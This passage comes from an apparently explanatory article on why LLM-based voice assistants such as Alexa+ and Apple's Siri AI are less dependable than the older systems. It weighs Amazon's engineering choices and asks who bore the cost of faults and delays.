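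Customers could run into faults often even if Panay is right that the faults are corner cases. Suppose a home might have any of 200 unusual features, such as a duplicate lamp or a mislabeled Spotify account, and each feature is present in 1% of homes and breaks something there. If the features are independent, the chance that a home has none of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so about 87% of homes have at least one fault.

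### Could Amazon have kept the old reliability?

After talking to Riedl and Jain for the Verge article that Digitpatrox reposted, Tuohy concluded that companies could make the new assistants do almost exactly what the old ones did, but that it would take a lot of work, "possibly work most companies just aren't interested in doing". New abilities offer more money and excitement than controlling lamps does. If she is right, Amazon is uncertain whether a customer's lights will come on partly because of how it chose to use its engineers' time.

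Jain describes the approach as releasing a product quickly, collecting data and improving it, "at the cost of those few years of people wrestling with it". But if he is right that the new technology will never match the old one at the old tasks, developers would need to keep the old technology for those tasks to recover the old accuracy, as Home Assistant does.

A former Amazon manager told Goldman that he had increasingly thought Alexa would need two separate systems, at least for a while, one for its old functions and one for conversation, but that his superiors wouldn't consider it. When Amazon laid him off in November 2023, the message was still that "we need to basically burn the bridge with the old Alexa AI model". Losing his job may have made him less fair to his managers, and Amazon's plans may have changed afterwards. Still, his account is the most direct support for Tuohy's argument,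 because it suggests that a more dependable design was available and that managers ruled it out.

They may have had good reasons. Two systems cost more to maintain than one, and something has to decide which one gets each request. Apple tried building on the old Siri and gave up. Outsiders can also easily say that enough work would solve a problem when nobody has shown how much work it would take.

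In any case, the argument covers only part of the uncertainty. If Amazon had spent more on the old commands, it could have told customers with much more confidence that "turn on the lights" would work, but it still couldn't have told Rupanagudi whether Alexa+ would notice that nobody had fed his dog. Riedl expects language models to become more reliable, but says developers keep pushing them into areas where they aren't.

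Other companies are now responsible for some of the repair work. Amazon (2026) lists Bosch, Whirlpool and iRobot among the first brands to connect their products through its new toolkit. This may help the buyer with the coffee machine, but whether it works for her now depends partly on how much Bosch is willing to spend on the connection.

### Who bore the cost

Someone who bought an iPhone 16 in autumn 2024 because of the advertisements waited about two years for the feature, and if she lives in Germany she was still waiting at the end of October 2026. She still had the old Siri, which according to Tuohy would nearly always turn on the lights if the user got the words right. Apple harmed her by advertising a feature it couldn't yet make work, and the delay only made this obvious. Joswiak said that releasing the feature with so many errors would have disappointed customers more than delaying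 it, which is probably true, but not advertising it would have disappointed them least.

Amazon's volunteers encountered Alexa+'s faults at home. 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri* mentions a New York Times review in which Alexa+ ignored a request to cancel an alarm. But the volunteers had asked for the new version and knew it was unfinished. Many of them also benefited, for example from an assistant that could understand Wroclawski's five-year-old, more than a year before Apple released anything similar.

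The volunteers' families hadn't asked for Alexa+. Panay said that when a customer turns it on, it comes on for all her devices, so her husband and children get it at the same time. If her husband only wanted Alexa to run the bathroom fan for 15 minutes, he still gets the new version's faults.

It isn't known whether Apple's customers got a more dependable assistant by waiting longer. Engadget's early testing found that Siri AI could answer complex questions, but doing so every time is harder. Somebody could find out by putting Siri AI and Alexa+ in the same 50 homes, making the same everyday requests several times a day for a month, and counting how many succeed.
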